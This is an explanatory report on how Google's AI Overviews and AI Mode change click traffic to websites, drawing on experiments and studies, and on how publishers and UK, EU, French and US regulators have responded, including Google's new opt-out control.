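The 38% fall applies only to searches with overviews, so a website's total loss depends on how many of its visits from Google come from those searches. If a site gets 1,000 visits a month from Google, and overviews start to appear on the searches that bring 400 of them, it would lose 152 visits, or about 15% of the total. Across all searches in the experiment, including those without overviews, people who saw overviews clicked about 19% less. A site that explains how to remove stains would probably lose more than an airline whose customers search for it by name.

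### What happened to Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimated the effect of AI Overviews on visits to Wikipedia. Google launched AI Overviews for everyone in the United States in May 2024 but didn't start bringing them to the European Union until early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe. The study therefore compared visits from search engines to English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, from December 2023 to December 2024. It used about 500,000 pairs of articles for German and 531,000 for French.

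In the study's summary figures, the average English Wikipedia article got 4,222 visits a month from search engines before overviews launched in the United States and 3,559 after, a fall of 15.7%. But the German versions also lost 10.8% of their search visits, even though overviews hadn't launched in Germany. If the English articles had lost only 10.8%, they would have averaged about 3,764 visits a month. The actual number was 5.45% lower, which is the study's estimate of the effect of overviews. The comparison with French gives 4.82%. Together, the two estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia a month.

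Xu and colleagues cite this research for a fall of about 15%, but the lower figures, from the October 2026 version of the paper, should replace that number.

The method assumes that, without overviews, search visits to the English articles would have risen and fallen in proportion to visits to the German and French ones, which nobody can check directly. If American readers had switched to ChatGPT faster than Europeans in summer 2024, for example, the study would wrongly count those lost visits as an effect of overviews.

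Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no clear sign that English traffic was already falling behind before the launch. They also calculated that their estimate holds if later deviations from the assumption are up to 40% as large as the biggest monthly one before the launch for German, or 35% for French, which isn't a wide margin. A comparison with Japanese articles gave a much larger fall of 16.5%, so the size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on the comparison language. The researchers trust the Japanese result only as evidence of the effect's direction, because the audience is so different and the period was shorter.

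The experiment's 38% is consistent with Wikipedia's 5%. The experiment counted only searches where Google had an overview to show, while the Wikipedia study averaged over all search visits, including those from other search engines and from countries without overviews. Google also showed overviews for fewer searches in 2024.

Some sites may gain from overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found Reddit communities had more comments and more commenters after exposure to overviews. Reddit is one of the sites overviews cite most, though it often doesn't rank near the top of the ordinary results. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the sites cited in overviews weren't on the first page of results for the same search, so an overview can show users a site they would otherwise have missed.

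### Why falling traffic doesn't prove the cause

The best-known tracking study, published by the Pew Research Center in July 2025, found that Americans clicked ordinary results about half as often when a page had an AI summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives matching figures. People in its panel clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

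Google said Pew's study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported. This kind of comparison can overstate how many clicks overviews take away from websites. Google shows overviews for some questions that have short answers, such as how many ounces are in a pound, and many people wouldn't click on anything after such a search even without an overview.

The randomized experiment helps measure how serious this problem is. In its control group, searches with an overview led to 40% fewer clicks than searches without one (0.38 compared with 0.63 per search). When the extension hid the overviews, searches that would have shown one led to nearly as many clicks as the others (0.61 compared with 0.66). So the overviews caused most of the gap in the control group, and a simple comparison like Pew's would have given almost the right answer. This makes Pew's result more believable,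 although its panel saw overviews much less often, on about 18% of searches.

The next table gives other figures that PPC Land and Xu and colleagues report. Ahrefs and Seer Interactive are marketing firms, and Digital Content Next is a trade group for publishers. All the figures predate the overhaul.

| Source | Data | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ahrefs, April 2025 | 300,000 search terms | 34.5% in clicks to top-ranking sites when an overview appears |
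| Ahrefs, February 2026 | A follow-up to the 2025 study | 58% in clicks to top-ranking pages |
| Seer Interactive, November 2025 | 42 client organizations, June 2024 to September 2025 | 61% in the organic click-through rate on searches with overviews, and 68% in the rate for ads |
| Digital Content Next, 2025 | A survey of premium publishers, covering eight weeks in mid-2025 | 10% in visits from Google Search compared with a year earlier, for the median publisher |

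Overviews may not explain the 68% fall in ad clicks that Seer reported. The experiment found no change in ad clicks when overviews appeared. It recorded too few ad clicks to rule out a small effect, but it would probably have detected a fall of 68%. Something else may therefore have reduced ad clicks for Seer's clients, and it could have reduced their organic clicks too.

A publisher's own traffic is even harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues mention the music site Stereogum, which blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell by 90%. Overviews may well have caused much of these losses, but a travel blog can also lose visitors because Google changes its ranking, people plan their trips with a chatbot, or they watch videos instead. Separating these causes requires a comparison with what would have happened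 without overviews, which the experiment's hidden-overview group and the German Wikipedia articles provide.

Losing visits directly reduces advertising income for many of the sites that overviews rely on. Xu and colleagues found display ads on at least 50.6% of the pages that overviews cited.

### AI Mode before the overhaul

Early evidence suggests that AI Mode reduces clicks to outside websites. The experiment's third group, which used AI Mode, made 0.36 such clicks per search, about 31% fewer than the 0.52 in the control group, which used ordinary Search with overviews. The real gap may be larger, because the researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, however many questions it contained.

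This comparison is much less reliable than the one for overviews. Many people assigned to AI Mode removed the extension or got around it, in some cases by installing another extension that forced Google to show plain web results. Those who stayed may have been people who click less anyway. They rated their satisfaction with Google at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.0 in the control group.

The researchers also sent every search to AI Mode, including searches by people who just wanted to reach a particular website. Normally, people can use AI Mode only for questions that suit it. Google has since changed the model and the links, so the figure may not describe AI Mode in December 2026.

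### Google's case

Google CEO Sundar Pichai told investors in July that the company's AI features were sending websites billions of clicks every week, and Google repeated the figure in December.

Google has also said that it sends billions of clicks to the web every day. That older, daily figure covered all of Search, including the ordinary results, while the weekly one covers only AI features, so comparing them doesn't show that clicks have collapsed.

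The numbers are too vague to work out what share of clicks comes from AI features. If Search as a whole sent 5 billion clicks a day, or 35 billion a week, "billions" from AI features could mean 2 billion (6% of the total) or 9 billion (26%).

Even an exact count of clicks from AI overviews wouldn't show whether websites gain or lose visits. Someone who clicks a recipe in an overview might have clicked the same recipe in the ordinary results. And if nine other people read the overview and leave, the count doesn't include the visits they might otherwise have made.

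Google also argues that the remaining visits are worth more. According to PPC Land, Reid said in 2025 that overviews produce "higher-quality clicks" from people who stay longer on the site and are more likely to buy. That is plausible, since someone who clicks after reading a summary presumably wants more than the summary offers.

Agarwal and Sen tested part of this claim by comparing people who saw overviews with people who didn't. They found no meaningful difference in how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything, or how long they stayed. So the clicks that overviews removed don't seem to have been mainly accidental or disappointing visits.

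The test doesn't settle the question completely. It didn't measure purchases, which matter more to a store than time on the page. In an article about the experiment, Agarwal and Sen say that links inside overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks. Even if those visits were unusually valuable, then, they would hardly have changed the average.

### More links in October 2026

On October 15, 2026, Google moved the links in its AI answers higher, added more of them, and gave the links at the end of an answer thumbnails and a more clickable design. Gangwar reports that Google was also testing a section of links to official websites at the top of AI Mode answers. Someone who asks about an airline refund, for instance, could go straight to the airline's refund page.

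Some of the new links don't lead directly to a publisher. Clicking a creator's name in a video result first opens a profile page on Google (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*). In September, Google had also put ordinary-looking links at the bottom of AI Overviews that opened a follow-up question in AI Mode (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages*).

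Schwartz welcomed the October changes but wrote that Google's repeated efforts to get people to click from AI answers seemed to be failing. The experiment suggests that the links would have to work far better to make up for the clicks websites lose, at least for overviews like those of early 2026. If 8% of clicks on searches with an overview came from the overview's own links, those links produced about three clicks per 100 searches. Doubling that would add three more, while websites lose about 23 because of the overview.

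### The new click data in Search Console

For months, website owners couldn't check any of this on their own sites, because the AI reports in Search Console didn't count clicks. When Schwartz asked for click data in October, Google said only that it would add more metrics over time.

On December 1 Google began adding to the reports clicks and the click-through rate, which is clicks divided by the number of times users saw a link. The reports show groups of searches on similar topics rather than individual searches. Google says many AI searches are so unusual that listing them could compromise people's privacy.

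When it released the new reports, Google said that half of the sites that appear in its AI features every day get a higher click-through rate from those features than from Search overall (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). The statistic leaves out sites that AI features rarely or never link to, and it gives a small blog the same weight as a national newspaper.

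A site can lose visitors even if its links in AI features have a high click-through rate. Suppose a site's links used to appear in search results 10,000 times a month and get 500 clicks, a rate of 5%. After Google adds AI Overviews, the ordinary links still appear 10,000 times but get only 300 clicks, while links in the overviews appear 1,000 times and get 40. The rate for overview links is 4%, higher than the new overall rate of about 3%, but the site has lost 160 of its 500 monthly visits. Overviews can lower the rate for ordinary results, which makes their own rate look better in comparison.

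The first independent checks were mixed. Southern (*Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, 2026) found that across ten sites, the combined click-through rate from AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate from web search. In a newsletter for publishers, Wilson-Beales (*Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, 2026) found that Google's claim wasn't true of most of the sites he checked, though he cautioned that they weren't a fair sample of the web. Schwartz (*Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, 2026) wrote that other site owners reported rates that were the same as in ordinary search or better. He thinks the rate depends on the search and on whether the AI answer leaves people a reason to click.

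Wilson-Beales also compared two periods. In the second, Google's AI features showed links to all of his sites more often, but the click-through rate fell for most of the sites. A site can still get more clicks when its rate falls. If its links appear twice as often and the rate falls from 4% to 3%, it gets 50% more clicks from AI features.

These reports are the first click data from Google that cover AI Mode since the overhaul, but they can't show how many visits AI answers have displaced, as Wilson-Beales points out. Google advises site owners to learn from their pages with a high click-through rate and to compare periods (Schwartz). An owner could also check whether total visits from Google fell as AI features showed the site's links more often. But the German Wikipedia articles lost a tenth of their search visits in 2024 without any overviews, so a fall of that size on one site wouldn't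 be enough to show that AI answers caused it.

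## How did publishers, critics and regulators respond?

Publishers objected to the May overhaul mainly because Google makes its AI answers from their pages and sends them fewer readers. Two weeks after the overhaul, the British competition authority ordered Google to let websites stay in Search while keeping their content out of those answers. Google has since offered that choice worldwide. No authority appears to have made Google pay for the content its AI answers use.

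### Content without payment

In the week of the overhaul, the financial analyst Richard Kramer told The New York Times that Google was "reducing everyone to raw data providers", according to TechRepublic's *Google Gives Search Its Biggest AI Overhaul in 25 Years* (2026). One publisher's head of audience said in Digiday's *Media Briefing* that they had already given up on Google as a main source of visitors.

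Publishers were complaining before the new search box launched. They had let Google copy their pages because Google sent people back to them. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), records an argument from two groups, Corint Media and the Movement for an Open Web, that publishers had agreed to copying only for search results and links, and that AI answers go further. In May 2025, when AI Mode opened to everyone in the United States, Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' association, called Google's use of content without anything in return "the definition of theft".

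Copyright law determines whether the use of publishers' work is theft in the legal sense, and the CMA left copyright to the British government. The commercial complaint is a separate matter, because publishers can lose money even from a lawful use of their work.

On June 3, Google replied that its AI features contain prominent links and that people now ask "entirely new kinds of questions", which gives websites new chances to reach them. Some sites may benefit in this way, but that doesn't answer the complaint that AI Overviews reduce visits overall. The randomized experiment supports that complaint.

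Google also told the CMA that publishers might free-ride. A site could stay in AI answers for the traffic while refusing to let Google use its pages for the model training that makes those answers possible. But the site would still be contributing facts to the answers.

### No way to refuse

Until June, a website that disliked these terms had no good way to reject them. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 Odysseas Papadimitriou, chief executive of the personal finance site WalletHub, blocked 40,000 of the site's pages from Google's index and compared Google to the Mafia approaching a restaurant owner. Blocking the pages kept them out of AI answers, but also out of ordinary search results.

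Few small sites could do without visitors from Google. The founder of a Berlin guide for expatriates reported in May 2026 that AI Overviews had reduced the site's traffic by 70%, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. One site's figures can't rule out other causes, but a site that has lost that much traffic can hardly give up the visitors it still gets from Google.

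At a conference in London in February 2026, a Google executive described letting publishers opt out of AI Overviews as a huge engineering challenge. Google began testing an opt-out less than four months later, on the day the CMA ordered it to provide one.

### One answer and fewer choices

Other critics worried about the effect on users. Sarah T. Roberts, who directs the Center for Critical Internet Inquiry at UCLA, told NPR that Google's rankings had always been "inscrutable to end users" and that AI would make them even harder to understand (Michigan Public carried the report). Users already can't see why one page outranks another in a list of links, and with an AI summary they also can't see what the model left out.

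The technology analyst Carolina Milanesi made a similar point about shopping. Someone who asks an agent to find a pair of Jordans may not know whether it compared shops or picked one that had paid to appear.

Elizabeth Reid, the head of Search, replied that people want "a mix of both" AI and the web, not only one or the other. That description fits a results page with an overview above the links well, but it is less convincing for AI Mode, where the model selects which links to show.

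Users also had no choice about the new search box. Google replied that AI Mode is still optional, but that doesn't help people who object to AI Overviews.

The change had some qualified support outside Google. Despite her doubts about choice, Milanesi expected Search to become richer and shopping easier.

### What website owners can block

Many websites block AI companies' crawlers in robots.txt. This doesn't affect Google's AI answers, because Google makes them from pages it collects for Search. Website owners have several other controls but can easily choose the wrong one.

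| Control | What it blocks | What remains, or what it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking another company's crawler | That company's visits, if its crawler obeys | Google can still use the page in AI answers |
| Google-Extended, an entry in robots.txt | Training of future Gemini models, and use of the page to inform answers in the Gemini app and Google's Vertex AI | AI Overviews and AI Mode can still use the page |
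| nosnippet, a tag on the page | Use in Search's AI features | The ordinary search result loses its text extract |
| noindex, a tag on the page | Any appearance in Search | The page gets no visitors from Search |
| Search generative AI control, new in June 2026 | Use in AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles | Training continues unless the owner also uses Google-Extended |

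The nosnippet entry comes from Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency. The tag was the closest thing to an opt-out before June, but it also removes the description from a link, which gives people less reason to click.

The new control, a setting in Search Console, took effect on June 17, at first only for British sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls*. By August 31, Google had extended it to all websites worldwide, Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reported. Google includes every site in its AI features unless the site's owner opts out.

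After an owner opts out, Google stops linking to the site in AI answers and stops using its pages to write them. The change usually takes a day or two. Google promises not to use the choice as a ranking signal in the rest of Search. It also warns on its help page, *Search generative AI control*, that content from other sites will remain and "may appear similar to yours".

According to Google's help page, a site owner can apply the control to one section of a site by registering that section as a separate property, although PPC Land describes the control as all-or-nothing for a whole domain. A newspaper could withdraw everything under example.com/recipes/ and leave its news in. If its recipes and news share a folder, it needs a control for individual pages, which the CMA has ordered Google to provide by March 3, 2027.

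Neither the new control nor Google-Extended can undo past training. Google told the CMA that removing content already added to its models wouldn't be feasible.

### What happened to publishers that blocked AI crawlers

The best evidence on blocking comes from Zhao and Berman's *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, first released in December 2025 and revised in April 2026. About three-quarters of the top publishers had blocked AI crawlers, starting in mid-2023. Because they did so at different times, Zhao and Berman could compare each publisher that had just blocked crawlers with others that hadn't yet blocked them or never did.

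In the six weeks after large publishers blocked crawlers, their weekly visits fell by about 7% relative to the others. The traffic estimates came from two commercial services and could include visits by bots, so part of the fall might simply be the blocked crawlers' missing visits. Zhao and Berman therefore also looked at a panel of American households, which records browsing by people, and found a fall of about the same size, but with a wider margin of error. The estimates for smaller publishers were also negative but imprecise.

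The researchers suggest that chatbots may have mentioned these publishers less often after the block, so fewer people thought to visit their sites, or that the publishers may have lost clicks on links in chatbots' answers. They favor the first explanation because chatbots sent publishers few visitors at the time. But six weeks seems a short time for people to stop thinking of a newspaper. Publishers also chose when to block, and some may have done it because they expected trouble, in which case part of the fall would have happened anyway.

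The main analysis stops in May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews, and covers crawlers that gather text for AI models. It doesn't test Google's new opt-out, which has a different drawback. A site that opts out loses its links in Google's AI answers but keeps its place in the ordinary results.

### Will publishers opt out?

A site that opts out alone may gain very little. If ten news sites report the same rail strike and one opts out, Google can still write its overview from the other nine. The site that opted out loses its chance of a link in the overview, and people who get their answer from the overview still have no reason to scroll down to its article.

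If all ten sites withdrew, Google might have nothing to summarize, but each site would be better off staying while the other nine withdrew. A publisher with an exclusive investigation or its own test results has more bargaining power, because Google can't get the same facts elsewhere until someone copies them.

Search Engine World's *Google Webmaster?* dismissed the opt-out control as a button without "a new deal" and too limited to be useful. At an industry event in July, publishers were told it would be a "travesty" if they didn't take the chance to opt out, but some can't because of new agreements with Google, according to *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026).

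Google doesn't appear to have said how many sites have opted out. It has to give the CMA data on the use of each control, and the CMA expects to require Google to publish at least a summary of those reports.

### The United Kingdom

British regulators acted first. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which means substantial and entrenched market power. The designation lets the CMA write rules for Google but doesn't imply that the company broke the law. The CMA proposed its rules on content in January 2026 and imposed them on June 3.

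Besides providing an opt-out, Google must:

- attribute content clearly and accurately in AI answers and give users a clear way to reach it;
- explain how it uses publishers' content;
- give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI features.

The rules bar Google from downranking a site for opting out, in the UK or elsewhere. They also bar it from getting around an opt-out, for example by paying another company to crawl the site, though it may still use open-source collections of web pages. The rules apply to answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the website is based.

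Most of these duties were due to take effect on December 3, 2026. In its draft, the CMA had asked for impressions, clicks and click-through rates, and Google began adding clicks to its AI reports on December 1. When Google launched the reports in June, it promised only to add more figures over time, so it probably added clicks when it did because of the deadline.

DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, and the PPA, which represents magazine publishers, wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. A site might feel it has to appear in AI Overviews because they are so prominent, yet want to stay out of AI Mode. Google argued that the two were "increasingly functioning as a unified experience", a claim that the May overhaul strengthened. The CMA decided against the extra controls because they would add complexity and there was not enough evidence that publishers needed them.

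The CMA sided with publishers on page-level controls. Google had objected that these would mean constantly recrawling pages and would confuse users. The CMA said it had seen no evidence of the extra crawling, and noted that Google already offers similar page-level settings for other purposes.

The CMA also dropped a proposed requirement for Google to provide figures on the factual accuracy of its AI answers. It reasoned that publishers couldn't compare the figures with those of Google's rivals, which wouldn't have to disclose theirs. The requirement could have given outsiders an error rate from Google itself.

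The PPA welcomed the final rules, and the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* was cautiously positive. The main gap in the rules is payment. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? wanted the CMA to speed up work on fair terms for content. The CMA said it would watch how Google carried out the changes announced in May and, if necessary, bring forward measures "to ensure a fair exchange of value". Such measures could go beyond letting publishers refuse use of their content and affect what Google pays them.

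### The European Union

The European Commission has been investigating since December 2025 whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks competition law. In July 2026 it sent publishers a questionnaire about the new opt-out, with answers due by August 28. The Commission asked whether they planned to use the opt-out, what would persuade them to, and what they thought of Google's decision to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026).

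The questions suggest the Commission hasn't accepted the opt-out as sufficient. If publishers say they can't afford to use it, the Commission will have more reason to demand something else. The investigation could end in binding changes to Google's practices or a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. It was still open at the end of October, and there has been no sign of a decision since.

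Google faces separate demands under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for very large online platforms. On July 16 the European Commission told Google how it must share anonymized search data with competing search engines. AI chatbots that can search the web also qualify to receive the data, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

Rivals will get search records daily for five years at prices based on cost. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that Google had wanted to remove more than 90% of unique queries from the data and lost. Those queries matter more as questions get longer. Thousands of people may type "weather paris", but perhaps only one will ask for a quiet hotel that takes two dogs and is near a particular hospital. Without such queries, a rival would learn mostly about searches it could already handle.

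Google is expected to start sharing its data with competitors in January 2027, though it can challenge the decision in court, according to Cyprus Mail's *European Commission imposes new binding rules on Google* (2026). The order could help competitors improve, but it won't directly bring publishers any visits or money. A chatbot that uses Google's data to improve its search may also answer questions without sending readers to websites.

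In July, the European Commission fined Google for favoring its own shopping, flight, train and hotel services over those of competitors in its rankings (*Case DMA.100193*, 2026). If the Commission applied the same principle to AI Mode, Google would have to be careful about recommending its own booking and shopping tools there.

### France

AI Overviews and AI Mode reached France only on July 22, 2026, about two years after overviews began spreading in other countries. By then, the May overhaul had already brought the new search box to users elsewhere. Boero (2026), in *Google lance aujourd'hui la plus grosse révolution de son histoire*, reported the French launch alongside press publishers' concerns.

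Google and the French press have long argued over "neighboring rights", which let publishers charge for reusing extracts from their news. French regulators have fined Google for failing to agree terms. These disputes may explain the late launch, though that is only a guess.

A publishers' association complained to France's competition authority within three weeks of the launch. It asked the authority to follow its July decision against Meta, which required Meta to prepare a payment plan and resume talks with news publishers (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). Google had no immediate comment. If the authority agrees, the complaint could be the most direct route to payment, since the authority has enforced negotiations between Google and the press before.

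On October 29, five French organizations announced a complaint to the European Commission. They represent magazines, specialist titles, independent news sites, online services and digital marketing businesses, and call themselves the largest coalition of French website publishers ever to join such a case. They object that Google uses their content in features likely to replace visits to their sites, "without any transparency or effective control".

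The second part of that claim needs qualifying, because all French websites could use Google's opt-out from August 31, two months before the complaint, though some may have had to wait up to 40 days after the French launch. The Commission had just asked publishers whether the control is "effective". According to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026), the organizations say they have collected evidence since July, but their public statement has no traffic figures and they haven't published the complaint itself. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge how strong the complaint is.

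### The United States

American publishers have had less help from the authorities. In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The News/Media Alliance wanted the remedies to deal with AI Mode, but in September 2025 Mehta declined to require an opt-out for publishers. He banned exclusive deals to distribute Google Search and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, but let it keep Chrome.

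Google is also allowed to keep paying other companies to make it their default search engine. Critics thought this left the remedies too weak, and KGI (2026), an institute at Georgetown University, cited that criticism when it urged the CMA to do more for competition in Britain. Google and the US government both appealed in early 2026. As in Europe, the data-sharing order is meant to help rival search services, so websites would benefit only if those rivals grew and sent them readers.

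Chegg, an online education company, sued Google in February 2025, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, followed in September. Both argue that Google uses its power in search to make websites supply material for AI answers that compete with those websites. Google has called Penske's claims meritless. A court could award damages for lost business or order Google to stop tying AI answers to Search.

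The worldwide opt-out weakens the case for such an order, because American sites can now keep out of AI answers without leaving the ordinary results. It does much less to weaken a claim for damages, since both companies sued over visits they say they lost before the opt-out existed.
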